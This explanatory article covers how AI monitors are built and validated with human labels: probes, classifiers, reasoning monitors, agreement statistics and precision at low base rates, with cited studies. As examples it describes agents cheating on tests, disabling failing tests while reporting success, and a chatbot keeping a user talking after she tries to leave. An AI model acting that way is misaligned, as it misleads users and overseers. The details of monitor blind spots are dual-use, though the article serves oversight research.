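# Training AI monitors with human feedback: labels, costs and validation

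## What is a learned monitor, and where does human judgement enter?

A learned monitor is a machine-learning model that reads a record of what another AI system did, called a transcript, and scores how likely it is that the system misbehaved. The system being watched, called the monitored model, may be a chatbot or an agent, which is a language model that works through a task over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The transcript covers the conversation or agent run, including any tool calls and, where the developer has it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts.

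Developers build monitors because people cannot read everything that AI systems produce, and could not always judge it if they did. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives the example of a person who has to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. A "learned" monitor gets its decision rule from examples that people have judged, from text that people have written, or from both, rather than having the rule written out by hand. A mistake in the examples or the text will probably turn up in the monitor.

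How much a monitor catches depends heavily on how much of the transcript it can see. OpenAI compared two monitors on an agent that was learning to program and sometimes cheated on the tests of its code. The monitor that saw the agent's chain of thought as well as its actions caught far more of the cheating than the one that saw only the actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published nine months later, again describes reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone.

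### Origins

The earliest systems related to these monitors were content-moderation classifiers, which researchers were already building in the 2010s to find hate speech and abuse in online posts. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied human judgement to an agent's behaviour. People compared pairs of short segments of that behaviour, a neural network (the reward model) learned to fit their comparisons, and the agent then trained to maximise the predicted reward. Like a monitor, a reward model takes in behaviour and returns a number fitted to human judgement, but that number is used to train the agent, whereas a monitor's score goes to whoever must decide whether to step in. Developers also applied moderation classifiers to language models. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, described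 the one OpenAI had built to find sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm and harassing content in its own traffic. For the coding experiment of March 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, only a short prompt and the agent's transcripts. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in the accompanying paper that it could effectively monitor a model stronger than itself. A year later OpenAI was using the same approach routinely. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking was reading the tool use and reasoning of the company's internal coding agents and sending suspicious cases to people.

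### Three kinds of monitor

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model that developers have retrained to produce a verdict instead of text. They replace the last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score, then continue training on transcripts already labelled with verdicts. The model isn't given the rule behind those verdicts and has to infer it from what the bad examples share and how they differ from the good ones, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Changing the rule therefore requires retraining. Running a second model over all the traffic also adds to computing costs. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the increase at about 25% when Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku screens the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

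An activation probe avoids most of that cost by reading the monitored model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. The probe is a very small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum of those numbers, and it adds almost no expense because the model has to compute them anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) attached probes to layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models with roughly a millionth of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues reported a more modest result, in which their linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. They also warn that nobody had yet tested these probes against attackers directly targeting them. A probe requires access to the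 model's internals, which outside customers of a commercial model do not usually have.

A reasoning monitor is a language model that receives instructions and a transcript and reasons before giving a verdict. The instructions can be a few lines, as with GPT-4o above, or a full written policy that defines which behaviour counts as a violation. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025, take a policy and a piece of content and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. A developer can change the rule by editing the policy. The models' stated weaknesses are that they are slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate.

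Companies combine different kinds of monitor. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with activation probes, then uses several layers of language models, and ends with a human response.

### A fault that no single message contains

Some misbehaviour is visible in a single line of a transcript, but subtler patterns are harder to detect because they depend on context, or on the order and repetition of actions that are harmless individually.

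Suppose a company wants its chatbot to let users end a conversation when they want to. Late one evening, a user planning a walking holiday with it writes that she ought to go to bed. The chatbot wishes her good night and asks whether she has bought her boots yet. She answers and adds that she really must sleep. It agrees that rest matters, then offers an idea for the second day of the walk. The conversation continues like this for fifty minutes. An annotator who saw any one of these replies alone would rightly call it friendly. The fault is that the user said six times that she wanted to stop, and each time the chatbot gave her a reason to stay.

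A keyword rule can't reliably detect a chatbot that keeps users talking after they try to leave. A rule that looks for "good night" followed by a question would flag many ordinary conversations and miss a user who writes that she is done for today. Counting goodbyes works somewhat better, but it fails when a user repeatedly says good night and then returns with another question. That conversation looks much like one the chatbot is prolonging, although the chatbot is only being helpful. The monitor has to work out whether the user or the chatbot is keeping the conversation going.

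Real cases have the same structure. Markov and colleagues point out that a threat to kill someone counts as violent content under their definitions but may be unobjectionable in fiction. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) includes a class of conversations in which the requests are harmful only in combination. A monitor can also learn to rely on keywords from its training data. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write example conversations with high and low stakes, the two kinds could be told apart by particular words in the first batch. The team changed how it generated the examples, then used a simple classifier based only on which words occur to remove those that could still be identified by a word such as "minor" or "trivial".

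### Where people enter

Human judgement enters at five points: people define the behaviour, label examples, correct the monitor's errors, review its flags and build the test set.

The phrase "let people leave" does not fully define the bedtime fault. Someone has to decide and write down, for example, whether the fault begins at the second goodbye or the fourth, and whether it counts if the user seemed glad to stay. In the experience of Markov and colleagues, a set of definitions usually has to resolve many corner cases before the people who apply it agree with one another.

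Those people, called annotators, produce labels, which are judgements of whether a transcript shows the behaviour sought, sometimes with a severity attached. Where OpenAI's labelling instructions were imprecise, annotators relied on their own opinions, and the inconsistent labels interfered with the classifier's training. In response, the team held regular calibration sessions to review ambiguous examples and disagreements, then made the instructions more precise. Models can also produce labels. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on conversations labelled by GPT-4o, and people checked only a subset. Cunningham and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts that Claude models had generated from a written description of permitted and forbidden content, so the human judgement was mostly in the description.

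Correction starts when someone notices that the monitor has learned the wrong pattern. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier could learn to treat any sentence of the form "X is hateful" as hateful content, whatever X was. They looked for such phrases with software and by having people try to fool the classifier, then added training examples to counter them.

Once the monitor is in use, a reviewer examines the transcripts it flags and decides whether anything is wrong. That decision may lead someone to shut down an agent or suspend an account. Annotators have a different job, which is to provide labels for training or testing the monitor, though the same person may do both.

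The test set needs human judgement because a monitor's accuracy can't be measured until someone has decided the right answers. Some test transcripts come from real traffic, ideally as an audit sample, which people draw at random with known probabilities and then label. Others are planted cases, which people construct to contain the misbehaviour. Even a reasoning monitor, which can start work from a policy alone, needs labels for testing. OpenAI scored gpt-oss-safeguard against a "golden set" of labels that it treated as correct. It had also trained the internal tool that the model is based on by rewarding agreement with human experts.

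### Scores, thresholds and rare misbehaviour

A monitor outputs a score. A probe typically gives a number between 0 and 1, while Pramod and colleagues had language models rate suspicion from 1 to 10 and averaged several ratings. The developer then picks a threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a transcript. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but raises more false alarms, so the choice depends partly on how many flags the reviewers have time to check.

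Suppose the chatbot company has 1,000,000 transcripts and 100 of them show the bedtime fault. The base rate, the share of all transcripts that show the misbehaviour, is then 0.01%. Suppose too that the monitor flags 90% of the transcripts that show the misbehaviour (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the fault | 90 | 10 | 100 |
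| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that do show misbehaviour. In this case it is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer opens around 112 flags for each real case. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Because misbehaviour is rare in this example, false flags far outnumber true ones. Perfect recall would add only ten true flags and leave precision at about 1%. Reducing false flags helps much more. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise precision to about 8%. For half of the flags to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false flag per 11,000 harmless transcripts. This is why Cunningham and colleagues judge their classifiers only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, and give extra weight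 to the low end. Accuracy is useless here because a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of these transcripts correctly.

The example's base rate is invented but plausible. Among user prompts that OpenAI sampled for its 2022 classifier, 0.04% (400 per million) involved self-harm and 0.017% (170 per million) involved hateful content with threats. At the example's recall and false-positive rate, those base rates would give precisions of about 3.5% and 1.5%. However, they measure what users typed, so they are weak evidence of how often a present-day agent misbehaves.

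Benchmarks hide the problem because they have to include enough bad examples to measure performance. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half the conversations were high-stakes. On a set like that, the same monitor from the example would have a precision of about 99%. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid measures that shift with the base rate and report recall at a false-positive rate below 10%. This allows a fair comparison between monitors, but a 10% false-positive rate would produce nearly 100,000 false flags in the example.

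A recall of 90% at a false-positive rate of 1% may also be optimistic. At that rate, the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested found 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model found 55%. Their monitors detected high stakes, not misbehaviour. None of the language models wrote out reasoning before answering, so a current reasoning monitor could well do better. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. Where a flag only triggers a closer look, a much higher false-positive rate is tolerable, and a probe, which takes little compute, can serve as the first filter.

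The number of missed transcripts, ten in this table, is the hardest cell to fill in for a real system. A reviewer who checks all 10,089 flagged transcripts can calculate the monitor's precision but can't tell whether it missed ten cases or a thousand. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

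## How do people decide what counts as misbehaviour?

People must agree on what counts as misbehaviour before they can count the cases a monitor misses. Suppose a coding agent repairs an invoicing program and reports that all the tests pass, but the user later finds that the agent had switched off two failing tests. An engineer files the complaint "the agent misled its user" and asks for a monitor that catches this kind of behaviour. Two annotators working only from that complaint would soon disagree. If an agent misread an error message and wrongly reported success, one annotator might mark it as misleading the user, while the other would call it an honest mistake.

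### From a complaint to a labelling guide

Annotators work from a labelling guide, which usually contains a definition of misbehaviour, some borderline cases with their verdicts, and a severity scale. Its writers test it on real transcripts before the main labelling begins.

A first definition might be "the agent tells the user something false about its work". That includes honest mistakes, which the company probably wants to record separately. It also misses an agent that switches off tests and then writes "all enabled tests pass", because the statement is true. A better version could be "the agent leaves the user with a false belief about what it did or found, by statement or omission, when the transcript shows that it had the correct information". Annotators can apply this without guessing at the agent's intentions, but they need to see the same evidence. An annotator who reads only the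 conversation will miss the tool call that switched off the tests, so the guide has to specify what annotators read as well as what they look for.

Annotators can also judge each part of this definition separately: whether the user was left with a false belief, what the agent wrote or left out to cause it, and whether the agent had the correct information. When two annotators disagree, comparing their answers shows which part they disagree on. Researchers have split up other vague concepts in the same way. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* divides misalignment into 18 "indicators" and uses activation probes to look for them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors judge written critiques of code. A critique might correctly describe a serious bug but also make a false claim, which makes it hard to give a single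 grade. The researchers therefore asked separately whether the critique covered all the severe problems, whether it caught a particular known bug, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall.

Borderline cases do much of the work in a guide. For the misleading agent, a first set might look like this:

| What the agent did | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off two failing tests and reported that all tests pass | Misleading | It had made the change itself |
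| Misread an error message and reported success | Not misleading | It never had the correct information |
| Reported that "the tests pass" after running three of forty | Misleading | The user would assume it ran them all |
| Reported success falsely, then corrected itself in the next message | Misleading, lowest severity | The false belief was brief |
| Mentioned the disabled tests near the end of a long summary | Undecided | Annotators disagree on whether a user would read that far |

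Annotators should rate severity on its own scale. Level 1 could mean that the false belief would not have changed what the user did, level 2 that the user would have acted differently but could undo the result, and level 3 that the result would be hard to undo. Annotators should record how sure they are in a separate field, or a doubtful case of serious misbehaviour will get the same score as a certain case of trivial misbehaviour. People also rate more consistently within a comparison than across separate tasks, so McAleese and colleagues showed contractors four critiques of the same code at once.

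In a trial round, three annotators might independently label the same 60 transcripts. A random sample would contain almost no misleading agents, so the team adds transcripts that already look suspicious. For each disagreement, the annotators point to the passage and the clause of the guide they relied on. Some disagreements will be mistakes, but others will reveal a gap in the guide, like the one in the last row of the table, that somebody with authority over the definition has to close. The team then tests the revised guide on new transcripts, since annotators will remember the decisions on the old ones.

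### Criteria change as people grade

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people don't fully settle their criteria before they start labelling, which makes it hard for a team to finish its guide first. They gave nine practitioners who built products on language models a tool called EvalGen, which writes automatic checks on a model's output. The participants assessed GPT-3.5-Turbo's attempts to extract the names of well-known people and things from 100 tweets. They chose criteria for a good answer, graded answers as good or bad, and looked at how well the automatic checks agreed with their grades.

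Participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues worked out their criteria by grading answers, even though they needed criteria to grade. The researchers called this "criteria drift". Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any answer in which an extracted item was not a proper noun. After seeing more answers, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Several participants wanted to go back and change earlier grades. One of them twice gave a bad grade to an answer without thinking it was bad, purely to stay consistent with earlier grades.

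People could also use the same words for different criteria. All the participants wanted no hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should not extract "Nike" at all if the tweet had it as a hashtag, while another wanted "Nike" extracted without the hash sign. The tool gave both the same check for the hash character, which matched only the second person's grades.

In this small study, volunteers spent up to 40 minutes on an easy task unrelated to safety, so it doesn't show how many labels would change in a large project. The mechanism probably carries over, though. Participants adjusted their criteria to fit what the model usually did, which is worrying for monitors. An annotator who reads hundreds of transcripts in which agents leave things out of their summaries could come to see this as normal and label more leniently without anyone having decided on the change.

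Two of the nine participants graded some answers before choosing any criteria, and both found it useful. Another, who had not, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. A labelling team can do the same by reading transcripts before it writes the definition. It can also record the version of the guide used for each label and have annotators relabel some old transcripts. If their verdicts change but the guide hasn't, the annotators' standards have shifted. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) lists this drift among the reasons that benchmarks built on unaided expert labelling can be unreliable.

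### Measuring agreement

A trial round needs a measure of how much annotators agree, but the percentage of matching labels is a poor measure when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, read the same 1,000 transcripts. Each marks 50 as misleading, with 25 transcripts marked by both.

| | Ben: misleading | Ben: not misleading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: misleading | 25 | 25 | 50 |
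| Ana: not misleading | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers gave the same label to 950 of the 1,000 transcripts, so their raw agreement is 95%. Most of that agreement comes from harmless transcripts that neither would ever have marked as misbehaviour. Two people who each marked 50 transcripts at random would also agree on most of the set.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, if each annotator kept their own rate of marking but chose the transcripts at random:

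κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Ana and Ben each mark 5% of transcripts. By chance they would both mark 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them and both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so their expected chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is 90.5%. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, which is a little under halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1). A negative kappa means less agreement than chance.

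If we treat Ana's labels as the truth and score Ben as if he were a monitor, his recall and precision are both 50%, even though he is trained and follows the same guide. A monitor with the same scores against Ana's labels might be no worse than a second annotator. Faulty labels also affect measured recall, which is one reason missed cases are hard to estimate.

Kappa depends on how common the behaviour is. If Ana and Ben had each marked 500 of the 1,000 transcripts and again disagreed on 50, raw agreement would still be 95%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.9. A kappa from a trial set full of suspicious transcripts therefore can't be compared directly with one from ordinary traffic. The same caution applies to published figures. McKenzie and colleagues report that their annotators agreed with one another on 77.6% of labels when marking conversations as high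 or low stakes. If those conversations split evenly between the two, kappa would be about 0.55, which is higher than Ana and Ben's even though the raw agreement is lower.

Annotators also agree more when they have something definite to check. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more about the quality of a critique when they also had a description of a known bug in the code. Transcripts with planted misbehaviour offer the same advantage, because whoever made the transcript can say what is wrong with it.

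### Seven annotators against a probe

Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong, and sometimes the transcript doesn't contain what they need. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave harmful requests to open models trained to write a long chain of thought. Annotators saw the request and the chain of thought but not the answer, and had to predict whether the answer would be safe (a refusal) or unsafe (compliance with the request). An automatic evaluator provided the correct labels by judging the actual answers.

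The annotators were seven computer science graduate students at Brown University who all worked with language models. Six were doctoral students. Everyone received instructions and an overview of how models refuse requests. One group also got 100 labelled examples to learn from, while the other relied on intuition. Both groups then judged the same 60 test examples.

Chan and colleagues report accuracy and F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). They calculated F1 for the safe answers, which were rarer, so it measures how well people identified the refusals. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two people.

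| Group | F1 | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labelled examples | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 0.290 |
| Without labelled examples | 0.57 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.07 | 0.502 |

Accuracy is a poor guide here too. In the main data from StrongReject, a collection of 313 harmful requests, about 27% of the answers were safe. If the 60 test examples had a similar mix, labelling every answer "unsafe" would have been about 73% accurate. The F1 scores are more informative. Random guessing in proportion to the mix gives an F1 of 0.27 on the main data, so people did learn something from the chains of thought, but not much.

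The group with examples did slightly worse on both measures. With seven people and this much spread, that is weak evidence that the examples did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. In interviews afterwards, annotators said that the chains of thought varied a lot and most of the examples were unsafe, which made it hard to find a pattern. One person spent more than an hour on the examples and still had no consistent strategy. Another found them intuitive enough and never went back to them. Some people relied on the length of the chain of thought, transition phrases or words such as "illegal", none of which reliably predicted the answer. This may also explain the lower kappa, if the examples led different people to different false clues. Annotators estimated that studying the 100 examples properly would have taken 12 to 20 hours.

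Chan and colleagues trained a linear activation probe on the same 100 examples, and it had a higher F1 on the 60 test examples than either group of people. It also beat GPT-4.1, even with all 100 examples in GPT-4.1's prompt. On the larger StrongReject test, the probe reached an F1 of 0.69, against 0.52 for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. The probe probably did better because the text was often a poor predictor of the answer. In one case, the model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, then answered it anyway. The probe could use the model's internal activations, which people can't read.

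This result is narrow, covering only refusals by open models that had no further safety training after learning to reason. It also concerns prediction, whereas most annotators of monitor data have the easier job of judging what an agent has already done. The practical lesson is to show annotators the outcome. The probe's training labels came from the finished answers, and training it on the students' predictions would have taught it their mistakes.

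### Is disagreement error?

When Ana marks a transcript as misbehaviour and Ben does not, one of them may be wrong. In that case, collecting several labels and taking the majority helps individual mistakes cancel out. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. High-quality raters had already supplied the correct verdicts. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes, from an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time.

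That is a smaller improvement than averaging should give in theory. If five people were each right 75.1% of the time, found every sentence equally hard and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The way the study handled ties may explain a little of the gap. Most of it probably comes from hard sentences that misled many people at once, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

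The other possibility is that Ana and Ben are both right by their own standards. *DICES Dataset* (2023) took this view of chatbot safety, collecting over 2.5 million ratings of only 1,340 conversations from large and varied groups of people. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the dataset uses a demographically balanced set of raters and treats their differences as diversity rather than bias. With that many ratings of the same conversation, researchers can check whether a particular group tends to find it unsafe, which they could not do with five labels per conversation. *DICES Dataset* acknowledges that better methods are needed to separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes, badly designed tasks and poor-quality items.

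How a team handles disagreement between annotators affects the training target, which is what the monitor learns to predict. Suppose ten annotators read the transcript in which the agent mentioned the disabled tests near the end of a long summary. Six are programmers, who say that any competent user would have read that far. The other four have never written code and say that the agent misled its user. If the team treats disagreement as error, it uses the majority label and the target is 0, the same as if all ten had found the transcript harmless. To preserve the disagreement, the team can instead use the share of annotators who marked the transcript as misbehaviour, here 0.4. The monitor's score then estimates the share of annotators who would object, and the team sets the threshold by deciding how large a minority is enough for a flag.

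The share of annotators who objected still doesn't show who they were. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed predicting each annotator's label individually. The developer decides the make-up of a jury, for example six programmers and six non-programmers. The system repeatedly fills those seats with annotators drawn from the dataset and predicts how each would label the new transcript. It averages the predictions within each jury and reports the median across the juries. In the invoicing example, a jury with equal seats would be evenly split, whereas the original ten leaned towards "harmless" only because the company happened to hire more programmers. The developer still has to choose the jury, but now does so explicitly. The method also needs enough labels from each person to predict that person's judgement.

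Each view suits different parts of a labelling guide. A majority vote or a more careful reading should settle questions of fact, such as whether the agent switched off the tests. Users themselves will differ on questions of judgement, such as whether a warning on the last line of a long summary counts as telling the user. A company that enforces a rule needs one answer, so it will probably have to decide and write the decision into the guide. It can make a better decision if it finds out which people disagree before it averages their labels, because averaging removes that information.

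### Help from model-written critiques

An annotator can easily miss two disabled tests in a transcript of several thousand lines. A model can read the transcript first and write a critique that quotes the suspicious passages and explains what is wrong with them. The annotator can then check those passages, which is much quicker than finding them.

McAleese and colleagues built an early system of this kind at OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then rated critiques of the altered code. The team used these ratings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write better critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about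 50 minutes on each example.

CriticGPT's critiques included nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints more often than people's did, and an annotator who believes a nonexistent bug is real will produce a wrong label. Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique and edited it produced more complete critiques than people working alone, with fewer nonexistent problems than the model's. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own.

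CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second annotator reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases judged the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second annotators who checked "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, and its critiques may have persuaded some annotators as well as informed them.

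Later experiments measured that persuasion directly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right but did not rise significantly when it was wrong, and 61% of participants still adopted its wrong suggestion. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) asked annotators to correct tables of emissions data that a model had filled in. Annotators showed a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected, which saves work. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, and bonus payments for the best performers did not improve accuracy.

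The information an assistant shows people seems to matter more than their motivation. Jain and colleagues tried ten forms of assistance on the sentences where their fact-checking model was least confident. The model was right on 60.5% of these sentences, compared with 71.3% for people voting without help. People relied too much on the model when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only search results and quoted evidence, they did better where the model was right and no worse where it was wrong. Using the model's verdicts on confident cases and these people's judgements on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. As people improved with practice, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them do worse.

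For the misleading agent, this favours a critique that quotes the line where the agent switched off the tests alongside the line where it reported success, and leaves the verdict to the annotator. Having the annotator record a label before seeing any critique may also help. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring a first decision reduced over-reliance. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* goes further by having experts write down what matters and using a model only to search the outputs for it. The experts then see no suggestions from the model, but the proposal is still a prototype.

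Critiques also make agreement between annotators harder to interpret. If two annotators believe the same mistaken critique, their agreement, as measured by kappa, goes up while their labels get worse. A majority vote among ten such annotators would not help, because they would all have made the same mistake. A team that uses critiques should therefore have annotators label some transcripts without them and compare the two sets of labels.

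## How is a monitor trained on human labels?

Suppose the company whose coding agent misleads its users now has 6,000 labelled transcripts, 300 of which show the fault. The team sought out suspicious transcripts to label, so this 5% is far above the base rate. It now has to train the monitor and choose a threshold.

### Splitting the transcripts

The team divides the transcripts into three sets. It fits the monitor on the training set, uses the validation set to compare versions and choose the threshold, and doesn't use the test set until the end. If the team measured performance on data it had already used to make choices, the estimate would be too high. If it keeps 70% of the transcripts for training and 15% for each of the other two sets, the test set has only 45 misleading transcripts. If the monitor flags 90% of them, its estimated recall has a margin of error of about nine percentage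 points.

A random split into training and test sets is unreliable when transcripts resemble one another. If an agent attempted the same repair twenty times, a monitor trained on fifteen of those attempts will easily classify the other five. All transcripts from one task should therefore go into the same set. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained monitors to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team made 2,147 long test prompts from short harmful requests, then removed 1,711 whose requests also appeared in the training data, leaving 436.

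The same team deliberately made its test data different from its validation data. The ordinary harmless prompts used to choose the threshold were unrelated to coding, while those in the test set were all about coding. This gives a better idea of how well a threshold will work when the traffic changes.

### The loss

Training adjusts the monitor's parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far its scores are from the labels. The usual choice is weighted cross-entropy:

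loss = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ [ *c*₁ *y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + *c*₀ (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ) ]

Here *N* is the number of transcripts, *y*ᵢ is the label of transcript *i* (1 for misleading, 0 for harmless), *p*ᵢ is the monitor's score, and *c*₁ and *c*₀ are the weights of the two classes. With both weights at 1, a misleading transcript that scores 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum. One that scores 0.1 adds 2.303, about 22 times as much, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on the loss. A computer calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats.

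The company has 19 harmless transcripts for every misleading one. Without weights, the monitor can get a fairly low loss by giving every transcript a low score. Setting *c*₁ to 19 and *c*₀ to 1 gives the two classes equal influence. It also increases the effect of some labelling mistakes, because a harmless transcript that an annotator wrongly marks as misleading now counts 19 times as much as a correctly labelled harmless one.

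A transcript's label can also be a fraction between 0 and 1, such as the share of annotators who objected. If that share is 0.4 and the weights are equal, the loss for that transcript is lowest when the score is 0.4.

Teams can also train a monitor without weighting mistakes by how serious they are. Kramár and colleagues used plain cross-entropy and considered seriousness only when they chose the threshold.

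### An activation probe in full

The simplest monitor to write down is a linear activation probe:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

The vector *h* contains the monitored model's activations at one layer for one token, which is a word or part of a word. In Llama-3.3-70B, the model that McKenzie and colleagues used, *h* is 8,192 numbers long. The vector *w* holds one weight for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives *w*·*h*, and *b* shifts the total up or down. The function σ turns that total into a score between 0 and 1. For example, −4 becomes 0.018, 0 becomes 0.5 and 4 becomes 0.982. The probe has 8,193 parameters, and training it leaves the monitored model unchanged.

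For a single example with a weight of 1, each training step changes *w* by a small multiple of (*y* − *p*)*h*. A misleading example that scores only 0.1 therefore moves *w* towards its activations, while one that already scores 0.99 barely changes it. After many steps, *w* points in the direction that best separates the two classes. This works when the monitored model already represents the concept as roughly a direction in its activations. If it doesn't, more labels won't make a linear probe work, although a slightly larger, nonlinear probe may. Kramár and colleagues passed the activations through a small neural network first.

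The team also has to choose a layer. McKenzie and colleagues compared layers using five-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the training data into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and rotating until each part has served as the test. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 of 80 and then slowly fell. Kramár and colleagues simply used the layer halfway through the model.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoided choosing which layers to use by joining the activations of every layer into one long vector. They were building Anthropic's defence against people who try to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and probes on fewer layers consistently let more attacks through. Even an all-layer probe takes little computation. They estimate that one on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open model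 Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for the separate 4-billion-parameter version.

### From token scores to one score

The probe produces a value for each of the thousands of tokens in a transcript, so the team needs a rule for combining these values (pooling). For example, in a transcript of 10,000 tokens, the misbehaviour might produce a signal *w*·*h* of 8 on ten tokens and 0 everywhere else. The mean signal is then 80 ÷ 10,000 = 0.008, while the maximum is 8. With *b* at −4, using the mean gives a score of 0.018, almost exactly what a harmless transcript would get, while using the maximum gives 0.982.

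The maximum has its own weakness. A harmless transcript in which one stray token happens to reach 8 gets the same high score. Other rules fall between these extremes:

| Pooling rule | Ten tokens of 8 in a row | One stray token of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| Maximum | 8 | 8 |
| Highest mean of any 10 neighbouring tokens | 8 | 0.8 |
| Highest exponential moving average | 7.99 | 4 |
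| Softmax average, temperature 5 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

The exponential moving average is updated at each token in order, and each new value is half the current token's signal plus half the previous average. A softmax average weights each token in proportion to *e* raised to the power of its signal divided by a "temperature", so tokens with higher signals count more. At a temperature of 5, which McKenzie and colleagues used, 9,990 low-signal tokens still far outweigh ten high-signal ones. At a temperature of 1, the average would be 5.99. An attention probe also takes a weighted average, but it learns a second vector that determines each token's weight.

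Kramár and colleagues measured the consequences on prompts that were mostly computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They had trained most of the probes only on short prompts and set all the thresholds on short prompts.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 88% | 0% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
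| Sum of 20 separate maximums | 0% | 82% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then the maximum | 3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

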